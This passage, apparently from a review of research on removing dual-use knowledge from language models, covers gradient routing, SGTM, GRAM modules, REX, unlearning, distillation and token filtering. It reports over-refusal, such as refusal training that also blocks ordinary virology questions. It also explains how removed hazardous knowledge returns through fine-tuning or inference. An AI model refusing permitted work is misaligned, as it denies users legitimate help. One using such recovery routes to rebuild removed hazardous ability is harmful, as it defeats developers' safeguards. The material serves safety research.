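The sum covers every part *u* that receives input from *v*. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. If α is 0 on a connection, the model learns nothing from that text through that connection.

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuilds them. They let the digits 0 to 4 shape the first half of the numbers and the digits 5 to 9 shape the second. A decoder that received only the second half could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A network trained without routing on only one group can still rebuild the other well. The separation therefore came from routing, since the digits share most of their features.

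The researchers routed a single token, "California", to one dimension of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million weights. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, so routing one token had also brought related, unrouted tokens into the same dimension.

They then tried virology in a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those units after training. The deletion raised the loss on hazard-related biology papers by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. The researchers then retrained the model briefly on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. The loss on biology stayed 0.18 above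 its original level, compared with 0.03 on web text, and the gap was nearly as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation. The deleted units had evidently held knowledge beyond those 20 tokens. But the rest of the model had also come to depend on the units, the same problem that Ghosal and colleagues met when they tried to confine memorized stories.

### Selective gradient masking

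In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduce this dependence with a variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. Before training, the developer reserves some MLP units and attention heads in every block as a compartment for the target subject. The table shows how the model treats each kind of text. The model always uses the weights outside the compartment to make predictions.

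| Text | Compartment helps predict | Compartment learns | Other weights learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeled as another subject | No | No | Yes |
| Unlabeled | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When training ends, the developer sets every weight in the compartment to zero.

Switching the compartment off for text on other subjects reduces the dependence, because the other weights learn to work without it. SGTM also blocks learning more precisely than Cloud and colleagues' earlier method, which blocked gradients at the activations. That distorted the learning of earlier layers and still let some protected weights change. SGTM instead calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the updates to the protected weights.

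Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on English Wikipedia, again targeting biology, using a 254-million-weight model with the same dimensions as Wybitul and colleagues' small transformer. In each block, the compartment had 64 of the 4,096 MLP units and 1 of the 32 attention heads. In total, it held about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model. The researchers labeled only a tenth of the other text as non-biology and left the rest unlabeled.

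The experiment compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and Earth and the environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is the share of training computation that the ordinary model could have skipped and still predicted the text as well as the model being compared.

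| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models used the saved computation to train on other subjects. SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it weakened the model slightly in history and geography and much more in neighboring sciences. Even the weak filter, which left every medical article in place, made the model somewhat worse on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

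The relearning test suggests that most of the biology knowledge was actually removed. The researchers trained each altered model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, or about 13 million biology tokens. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps, or about 92 million biology tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 325 steps. The SGTM model's general knowledge was slightly worse, which might have slowed its relearning, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge. The SGTM model then took about as long as the weakly filtered model. Its biology improved faster at first, however, so some of the knowledge may have been only superficially removed.

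The compartment also held less biology than these results might suggest. Even before the deletion, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, so it had never learned the subject well. The compartment may have been too small, or learning biology well may require changing weights that other subjects use. Shilov and colleagues tried a larger compartment of 256 units and also let biology text train some shared weights. The penalty was then 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. This model learned much more biology, and somewhat more of it remained after the deletion.

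### Why unlabeled text also collects in the compartment

No developer can label every relevant document. When a filter misses one, the whole model learns from it. A compartment can limit this through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

Suppose training on labeled papers has stored in the compartment the fact that a capsid is the protein shell of a virus. When the model later trains on an unlabeled article that mentions capsids, the compartment contributes the right word to the prediction, so little error remains to train the fact into the other weights. A similar process keeps single-source facts in the sinks of NULLs. The online essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* describes the compartment as a "path of least resistance" for dangerous facts, provided it is large enough to hold them.

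Absorption depends on the compartment being active on unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested DEMix, which sends labeled stories about forests through one set of MLP layers and everything else through another. Unlabeled forest stories therefore trained the general layers, so deleting the forest layers removed the subject only when every forest story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabeled text leaks outside a compartment. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with a compartment for Spanish, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabeled. After they deleted the compartment, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model whose training included only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so by this measure 0.7% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the other weights. Leakage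 decreased as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights. They also found that unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the compartment, as absorption predicts.

Spanish is an easy case, however, because most of its words never occur in English stories, so vocabulary alone is enough to determine which weights are useful. A hazardous virology paper shares much of its vocabulary with ordinary medical writing.

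### Four subjects in one model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built compartments for several dual-use domains in the same model. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each MLP layer, one per domain:

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in).

*E*_core is the normal MLP layer, which is always on. Each *Eᵢ* is the module for one domain, and *mᵢ* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules, one trained model can run in 16 configurations.

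The main model had about 800 million weights and four modules of 49 million weights each. Roland and colleagues trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text (mostly educational web pages and code) and about 40 million tokens from each of four special domains:

- **Virology** consisted of papers from Europe PMC, an archive of biomedical literature.
- **Cybersecurity** consisted of computer science papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems.
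- **Nuclear physics** consisted of papers from the US Department of Energy's research repository and a preprint archive.
- **Specialized code** consisted of programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

The general text also included ordinary research papers in the same format. Without them, a module might have seemed to contain virology knowledge when it had only learned the format of scientific papers.

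When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the paper, but the core and the other shared weights learn from such text in only some batches, about half for the 800-million-weight model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the shared weights as frozen on such text. On general text, the shared weights always learn, and in a fifth of the batches a randomly chosen module also takes part and learns. This trains the model to work with or without its modules.

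### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report results as compute ratios, which compare a model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data. The ratio is the point in the baseline's training at which it predicted a domain's text as well as the tested model does, divided by the full length of that training:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline).

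*L* gives the baseline's loss after a given number of training steps, and *L*⁻¹ converts a loss back into steps. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline.

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and its loss on virology after *s* steps is 6 × *s*^(−0.1), so its final loss is 2.23. Suppose another model has a loss of 2.39 with its virology module off. The baseline reached that loss after about 10,000 steps, so the ratio is 10,000/20,000, or 0.5. In this invented example, a loss only 7% higher halves the ratio.

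Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which it can learn from other text, so a ratio of 0.5 does not mean that the model has lost half of its virology knowledge. The ratio also does not directly measure whether the model could help someone carry out an experiment.

### How well the modules could be removed

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with four other methods. Data filtering trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one domain each. Two other methods trained a model on general text and then trained it further on each domain. One of these updated the weights of a full copy of the model, while the other, LoRA, kept the original weights fixed and trained small added matrices. The last method, MaxEnt, unlearned domains from a finished model by making its predictions on them close to random.

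In the 800-million-weight model, GRAM and LoRA nearly matched filtering on general text and on both the domains they kept and those they removed. Filtering needed five times as much training computation. Switching on GRAM's virology module brought the virology ratio to about 0.98, and LoRA's virology matrices brought it to about 0.95. The model evidently learned something from these specialist papers that could fit in 49 million added weights.

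To test relearning, the researchers trained the models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted relearning well, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect. A smaller experiment with children's stories showed the same pattern. It used a model with 26 million weights and treated four of 48 story topics, including alien encounters, as the special domains.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
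|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Performance on the topics MaxEnt removed recovered almost to the level of a model that had never unlearned them. The ratio of 0.78 for filtering means that a model that had never read a story about aliens predicted such stories as well as the baseline did after 78% of its training. It could do this because other children's stories teach most of what it needs.

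The relearning test on the dual-use domains was mild. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with about 300 million tokens of further training, hundreds of times as many as in this test. Roland and colleagues expect a removed domain to return partly after much more training, even in a filtered model.

GRAM did better than LoRA when several domains were on at once. Virology performance stayed the same with all four GRAM modules on, while LoRA got worse in every domain when the researchers added its matrices together. The researchers don't yet know why.

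### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping only virology and removing the other three domains. The training data grew with the model, and the special domains always made up 1% of it. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the ratio for the removed domains fell, and relearning restored less of it.

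The researchers suspect that a small model learns mostly general language from any text, while a larger one also learns details that appear only in specialist papers. If so, a module can remove more of a domain from a larger model. This would fit Cammarata's suggestion that larger models separate subjects more finely, but the researchers compared how well the models predicted text and did not look for separate neurons.

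Two other facts make the trend less reassuring. The relearning test used the same half million tokens at every size, about a fifth of what the smallest baseline was trained on in each domain but only 0.2% of what the largest was trained on, so relearning was bound to seem harder as the models grew. The ratios also compare each model with a baseline of its own size. Roland and colleagues note in a summary of the work that the larger models were still better in absolute terms than the smaller ones at the domains they were supposed to lack.

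At 5 billion weights, GRAM's ratio for virology rose well above the trend. The researchers had trained the smaller models on extra virology text to make up for a weakness in how updates were combined. They fixed the weakness for the largest model but kept the extra text. Results at the two largest sizes are also less certain because the researchers trained only one model per method at each size.

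### When half the labels are missing

The researchers also trained models with 400 million weights after hiding the labels on half of the training data. With filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabeled text as general text. With GRAM, they turned on every module for that text and updated all the weights.

With all the special domains removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. A compartment can therefore remove more than a filter when labels are incomplete, as Shilov and colleagues also found. Absorption is the likely explanation, but Roland and colleagues had not tested it directly in GRAM. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, slightly below the 0.99 for filtering.

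The labels were hidden at random, so the labeled half was representative of the unlabeled half. A real classifier makes more systematic mistakes, such as catching virology papers but missing forum posts. If the labeled text never resembles the missed text, the module may not learn anything that helps predict the missed text, and absorption would be weaker.

### What isolation costs

GRAM's developers can choose how often the shared weights learn from special text, which lets them measure how much a subject benefits from sharing. Roland and colleagues varied this setting in the children's story experiment.

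| Stories | Shared weights never learn from special topics | Shared weights always learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics kept | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics removed | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Removed topics after relearning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

When the shared weights could contribute to learning the special topics, the model got better at both those topics and general stories, but deleting a module removed much less of its topic. At the most permissive setting, a little further training brought performance on a removed topic almost back to the baseline's level.

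A developer therefore has to choose between a model that knows a subject well and one from which the subject can be cleanly removed. Shilov and colleagues' two versions of the biology compartment showed the same tradeoff. Cloud and colleagues argue only that routing may offer a better tradeoff than other methods, not that it avoids one.

How much isolating a topic hurts performance probably depends on the subject. A topic in a children's story requires few skills of its own, so sharing weights with other topics can help only a limited amount. Cybersecurity could benefit far more from the weights trained on ordinary programming, so isolating it might hurt performance more. The published sweep covers only children's stories, so it can't confirm this.

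### Why the averages can't rank the domains

GRAM's main results don't show whether it removed virology more cleanly than cybersecurity or nuclear physics, because they average over the domains and over five configurations. An average ratio of 0.5 for removed domains could mean that all four were close to 0.5, or that two were at 0.2 and two at 0.8.

In one experiment, Roland and colleagues plotted the four domains separately as they gradually turned each module up from zero to full strength. In every domain, the ratio rose steadily to about 1 while the ratio on general text stayed flat. This shows that each module worked, but ranking the domains would depend on how low the ratios were with the modules off.

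Even separate values for the removed domains would be hard to compare. The general text contained 2.4 billion tokens of code in other programming languages, which must help a model predict Lisp, but only 160 million tokens of general research papers. The researchers also repeated the Lisp text more often than the text from the other domains. A difference between two ratios might reflect these choices rather than how entangled the subjects are.

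### Nuclear physics

GRAM provides the most direct evidence on nuclear physics. WMDP has no nuclear questions, so Chen and colleagues' filtering experiment doesn't show whether removing text about nuclear weapons affected nuclear knowledge.

The GRAM experiment shows that a module can hold much of what a model learns from nuclear physics papers beyond what it learns from general text. In one example, the researchers measured the loss on each word of a sentence about how the energy of a nucleus changes as it splits. With the nuclear module off, the loss rose mainly on specialist terms such as "fission" and "scission", and hardly at all on grammar and general vocabulary. With the module on, the increase nearly disappeared. The researchers chose this sentence as an illustration, so it may show the effect unusually clearly.

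Specialist terms are also probably the easiest to separate. Nuclear physics relies on calculus, quantum mechanics and statistics, which a model can learn from other papers and textbooks. Those skills would stay in the core, and an engineer would need many of them. The experiment did not measure ordinary physics separately, so it does not show how much the removal damaged that knowledge. The papers also cover published science, and nuclear weapons engineering may be quite different because it depends partly on details that governments keep secret. A model could lack those details because they are rare in its training data, whether or not anyone builds a compartment for them.

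### Papers are not tasks

The same problem affects the other domains. The text for all three hazardous subjects consists of research papers, which are only part of what an attacker would use. The example sentence for cybersecurity is about how often an attack makes a machine learning model misclassify its input. Predicting that sentence well requires academic vocabulary, which a model could have without being able to find a flaw in a program, or lose while still being able to read code.

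The tests also measure only how well a model predicts text. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights and wasn't trained as an assistant, so it would probably have done poorly on practical tasks with its modules on or off. Nobody knows yet whether the separation lasts through the further training needed to make a chatbot. When Anthropic published the work, it had not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and was unsure whether it ever would.

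Roland and colleagues write that where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a desirable one, "clean separation may be impossible regardless of method."

### What an ordinary model does with the same text

None of these results shows that virology or nuclear physics is localized in an ordinary model, because the training rules created the compartments. Researchers have used the same methods to build compartments for Spanish, for Wikipedia's articles on the military and warfare, and for stories about deadlines, which few people would expect an ordinary model to store separately. When GRAM's rules let the shared weights learn freely, much of the knowledge went into those weights even though a module was available.

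*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* comes closer to testing ordinary models, because it applies its method, REX, to three already trained mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of the expert MLPs in each layer. REX finds the eight experts in each layer that the router selects most often for hazardous text relative to general text. It adds copies of them, weakens the originals, and trains the router to send hazardous text to the copies. It also trains the original experts on general text to work without the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and uses RMU to suppress the remaining hazardous knowledge.

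The table gives accuracy on WMDP. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers further trained the finished model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding the life-science sets.

| Model and domain | Original (%) | Copies deleted (%) | After RMU (%) | After further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 |
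| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 43.2 | 28.2 | 35.9 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 45.1 | 26.3 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 35.7 |

Deleting the copies alone left 56% to 90% of each model's margin above chance. RMU accounted for most of the remaining drop in biology. In two of the three models, further training then restored the biology score almost exactly to its level before RMU. Much of the biology knowledge had therefore stayed in the original weights, and RMU had only hidden it.

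REX can limit this rebound. If the developer puts the copies back during the further training and deletes them again at the end, the biology scores finish between 41.3% and 55.0%. But someone who downloads the released model would have to train it without the copies.

These results can't be used to rank the domains either, because the biology text was more than ten times as large as the cybersecurity text. In four of the six runs, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the training never changed the copied experts, so whatever they contributed was already in the original experts. This suggests that ordinary training had concentrated part of the knowledge in a minority of experts and left most of it elsewhere.

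The part that REX removed also included some ordinary biology and health knowledge. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% on ordinary biology and health subjects after RMU alone, but 68.2% when the copies were deleted as well. Its score on all other subjects fell only from 84.2% to 83.2%.

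## What diffuse knowledge means for each way of removing it

The same dangerous knowledge can be too diffuse for one removal method and localized enough for another, because each method depends on a different kind of localization. Unlearning works only if developers can remove the knowledge from the weights without harming other abilities. Data filtering requires the knowledge to be in text that developers can leave out of the training data, and refusal training requires the model to distinguish dangerous requests from others.

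### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) split the facts they wanted to remove into five parts. After unlearning all of them, they retrained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. As in the athlete experiments, if facts return that can't be inferred from the retraining data, unlearning must have hidden them rather than removed them from the weights.

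Their definition of removal is strict. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the trained weights and *U* the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had been founded in the other year, the weights after unlearning would look the same apart from random variation. Retraining gives a practical estimate of whether this is true.

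Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- **Years** pairs major events of the 20th century with their dates.
- **MMLU** uses that test's questions, grouped so that the retraining and test questions never come from the same group of subjects.
- **WMDP-Deduped** contains 785 of the biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP.
- **Random Birthdays** gives invented people random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

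They mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One was RMU, and another raised the model's loss on the target facts while lowering it on other text. The third trained the model on wrong answers. They measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

with both models retrained in the same way and tested on the held-out facts.

For the three datasets that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material during unlearning. The rate includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge still came back. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, or 79% of the original margin above chance. Even when the researchers applied RMU so forcefully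 that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining recovered much of the model's knowledge of the event dates.

For the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, which means little of the knowledge came back. An earlier version of the paper reported recovery for the birthdays too, because some names had accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays. Roger's companion post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, still gives the earlier result. The corrected result suggests that facts added by brief fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from the original training. Tests that use invented authors or people may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on virology.

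### What a quick recovery proves

A model may be able to infer related facts from one another, so Deeb and Roger dropped WMDP's skill-based questions, such as those about what a piece of code returns. These questions follow the same templates and rely on similar facts, so practice on some would help with others. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, using a filter so strict that most of the questions it discarded were probably suitable. They left out chemistry for simplicity and because Li and colleagues had not tried to unlearn it. Without the skill-based questions, their result applies to facts, and they acknowledge that the test can't easily cover a skill such as coding, because any two sets of coding problems draw on much of the same knowledge.

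Checking that the facts are independent requires a model that never learned them. For the birthdays, this was a copy of Llama 3 that had never seen them. After the same retraining, it scored at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. No such copy existed for facts from the original training, so inference may explain part of the recovery on WMDP. It is unlikely to explain most of it, since knowledge also returned on MMLU, where the retraining questions came from other subjects.

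The test could also miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because retraining on some facts might not expose the others. To see how serious this problem was, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be in the frozen layers. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test detected the hidden knowledge in this case.

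Another objection, from a commenter on Roger's post, was that perfectly removing Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap of just the right shape for a little retraining to fill. A reply pointed out that someone misusing the model could exploit that gap too. For safety, it may matter little whether the knowledge was hidden or just very easy to rebuild.

### Copying the behavior into a fresh model

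Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three had behaved alike before the Korean training, so the former bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights, and a test of behavior alone could not have revealed it. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the models were supposed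 to know addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

Unlearning may last longer if the developer follows it with distillation, which here means training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the fresh models resisted relearning far better than the unlearned ones, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

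Because training a fresh model is expensive, Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set its weights to

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where *N* is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. A higher α gave more resistance to relearning but required more repair. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

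Distillation helps with diffuse knowledge because it doesn't require finding the weights that hold it. But it doesn't fix entanglement, because the new model copies any damage that unlearning did to other abilities. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left a model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning than models distilled from better teachers.

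The results on hazardous subjects were also weaker. The damage-and-repair method made Gemma 2 2B more resistant to relearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, but the model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much text as its original training. Another possible reason is that hazardous biology overlaps more with the knowledge they wanted to keep than Korean does with English.

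### Choosing what to forget

Unlearning also needs a forget set, so a developer has to decide which text represents the subject to be removed. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several forget sets for biology and cybersecurity. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B with representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking. The expert sets came from WMDP. For the filtered sets, a language model picked out relevant passages from large collections of general text.

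| Forget set | Hazardous questions (%) | Neighboring subject (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, before unlearning | 67.5 | 72.9 | 50.2 |
| Biology, expert set | 28.0 | 69.7 | 48.7 |
| Biology, filtered set | 37.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Cybersecurity, before unlearning | 41.5 | 66.0 | 50.2 |
| Cybersecurity, expert set | 26.0 | 26.0 | 3.7 |
| Cybersecurity, filtered set | 25.5 | 56.0 | 46.8 |

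The neighboring subjects are college biology and computer security. In biology, the filtered set removed less of the hazardous knowledge than the expert set did, and it reduced performance on college biology to the level of guessing. In cybersecurity, both sets removed about the same amount, but the expert set damaged computer security knowledge far more and nearly destroyed the model's mathematical ability. With the same model and method, a domain can therefore look separable or entangled depending on the forget set. This is a reason not to treat the damage in any single unlearning experiment as a measure of how diffuse the domain is.

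Zhu and colleagues also had a language model write textbook chapters about the Harry Potter novels, and these worked better as a forget set than excerpts from the novels. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports that training on a small part of a forget set, even one chosen at random, can achieve much of the effect of using the whole set, and attributes this to a few influential keywords. Unlearning that depends mainly on keywords could easily teach a model to avoid a topic without removing the facts about it.

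More varied forget sets may also damage a model more. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) found in *UPCORE* that damage was correlated with how widely the model's internal representations of the forget set varied, and they reduced the damage by dropping outliers. A forget set for hazardous biology might range from the history of weapons programs to laboratory methods, so using it all at once could be especially damaging.

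Even a target with exact wording can be hard to isolate. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from reciting particular songs and books while preserving their ability to recite others and answer questions about all of them. They found text from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Elsewhere, they found the lyrics in a Python file and a restaurant review. A recent song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so deleting every copy of the song would leave those lines in the training data.

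The researchers tried to make each of six models forget 50 works. When they built the forget set with search tools, one unlearning method reduced the number of passages the models could recite by about 21% for the target works and 23% to 26% for the others. When they used the exact test passages instead, recitation fell by 99.4% for the target works but also by 86.3% for the others.

Jha and colleagues suspect that unlearning the targets also affected other works because works share supporting text, but the models may instead have learned to stop reciting in general. With identical forget sets from one search tool, three unlearning methods reduced recitation of the targets by 10.5%, 32.8% and 98.2%, but none spared the other works. These results may not carry over to hazardous science, because reciting a text is different from knowing a subject. Still, a developer who can't cleanly remove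 a song with known lyrics should expect at least as much trouble with virology, which has no official text.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering avoids having to find the right weights, but the unwanted text has to be separable from the rest. If a long article contains one dangerous sentence, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the sentence.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology. They flagged medical tokens with a small classifier that used the text on both sides of each token, since whether "virus" belongs to medicine or computing depends on its context. They excluded the flagged tokens from the training loss and, in one version, also replaced them with a placeholder.

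For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than document filtering did. With flagged tokens replaced, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. Medicine was thus easier to separate from biology by filtering tokens than by filtering documents, and the same might be true of hazardous biology.

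Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from using information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazard-related biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses held up when models were both trained further and given the abstract.

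O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model's help. The limit is therefore less serious for a single fact in a clear abstract than for material that is long, technical or scattered over many papers, where a capable model could do work that the person couldn't.

A model may also use its remaining knowledge to infer what the filter removed. *UnUnlearning* (2024) illustrates this with a model that has lost all knowledge of tigers. The model retains the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped" because it needs them for other animals, such as zebras, and it can combine them to work out what a tiger is. Removing these concepts too would damage its knowledge of zebras.

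Tests of this kind of recovery use simple rules of logic. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), for example, includes chains in which one fact implies a second, which implies a third. Scientific reasoning is much less tidy, and a model may produce a plausible answer that only an experiment could confirm. Passing such a test therefore wouldn't show that a model could recover a missing laboratory result. The small filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* inferred very little, but they answered without reasoning first. Roger expects rediscovery to become a bigger problem as models improve.

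### The argument from bottlenecks

A developer may not need to remove a whole domain, even a diffuse one. If a dangerous task requires a few rare details that the model can't infer, removing those details could be enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a task depends on ten independent details and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. It gets all ten right about 60% of the time, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If a developer removes one detail and the model has a 2% chance of guessing it, the figure becomes

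0.95⁹ × 0.02 ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3%. To get the same result by weakening everything equally, the developer would have to lower the model's accuracy on all ten details to about 65%, which would do far more harm to ordinary work.

The calculation holds only under demanding conditions: no other method can achieve the same result without the missing detail, the user can't look that detail up, and each wrong guess takes a lot of time or resources. If the user can test guesses easily, a 2% chance of success per attempt gives about a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts.

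Biology fits these conditions better than cybersecurity. Roger lists virology among the kinds of information that would be very hard to rediscover from scratch. Many biological facts come from measurement, and checking a guess can take weeks in a laboratory. Of the three groups of facts in the Wikipedia experiment, only unique facts can be bottlenecks, because a model could infer the others or find them elsewhere. Filtering seems to work well on unique facts, at least in small models.

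Running a program gives a result within seconds, so Roger puts known kinds of software vulnerability among the things a model could probably rediscover with enough thought. He still thinks removing knowledge of them would help, because people could watch the model's written reasoning while it tried to rediscover them.

Roger also argues that the approach could extend to skills, since skills depend on facts. For example, a model can't write Python without knowing Python's syntax. But every Python program uses that syntax, so removing it would also make the model useless to Python programmers. The approach can remove a skill only if the skill depends on facts that harmless work doesn't need. Removing information also can't separate two uses of the same skill. Roger's example is a model that should help students with hacking exercises but not criminals with attacks.

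The arithmetic experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues shows that a skill can be removed in a simple case. However, multiplication is repeated addition, so a model that could write out its steps might rebuild multiplication from the addition skill it had kept.

Someone would also have to know which details are the bottlenecks. Experts could list them, but the list would be dangerous and might leave out substitutes for the details it includes. The argument is promising but untested, because none of the experiments above removed only a few details and measured success on a whole task.

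### Keeping the knowledge so that the model can refuse

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that removing knowledge is the wrong goal, because a model refuses more precisely when it knows the answers it must withhold. Dangerous and harmless virology overlap, so a model that has learned only to refuse may refuse both.

Their method, token inoculation, has two stages. The researchers first trained a model further on hazard-related biology papers, with a special marker before each sentence that scored as hazardous. They scored each sentence by comparing it with two groups of keywords, one about manipulating organisms and one about clinical medicine. About 40% of the sentences received the marker.

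They then trained the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed before each answer. They also trained it to refuse 500 of those questions when the marker was absent. Ordinary users never receive a version with the marker switched on, so the model should refuse hazardous questions by default.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on questions without answer options. "Ordinary refusal training" used the same data without the marked answers.

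| Method | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Hazardous questions answered correctly (%) | Virology questions refused (%) | Virology questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 34.3 |
| Token inoculation | 87.9 | 5.3 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 94.7 | 2.0 | 48.2 | 21.7 |
| RMU | 0.4 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 24.7 |

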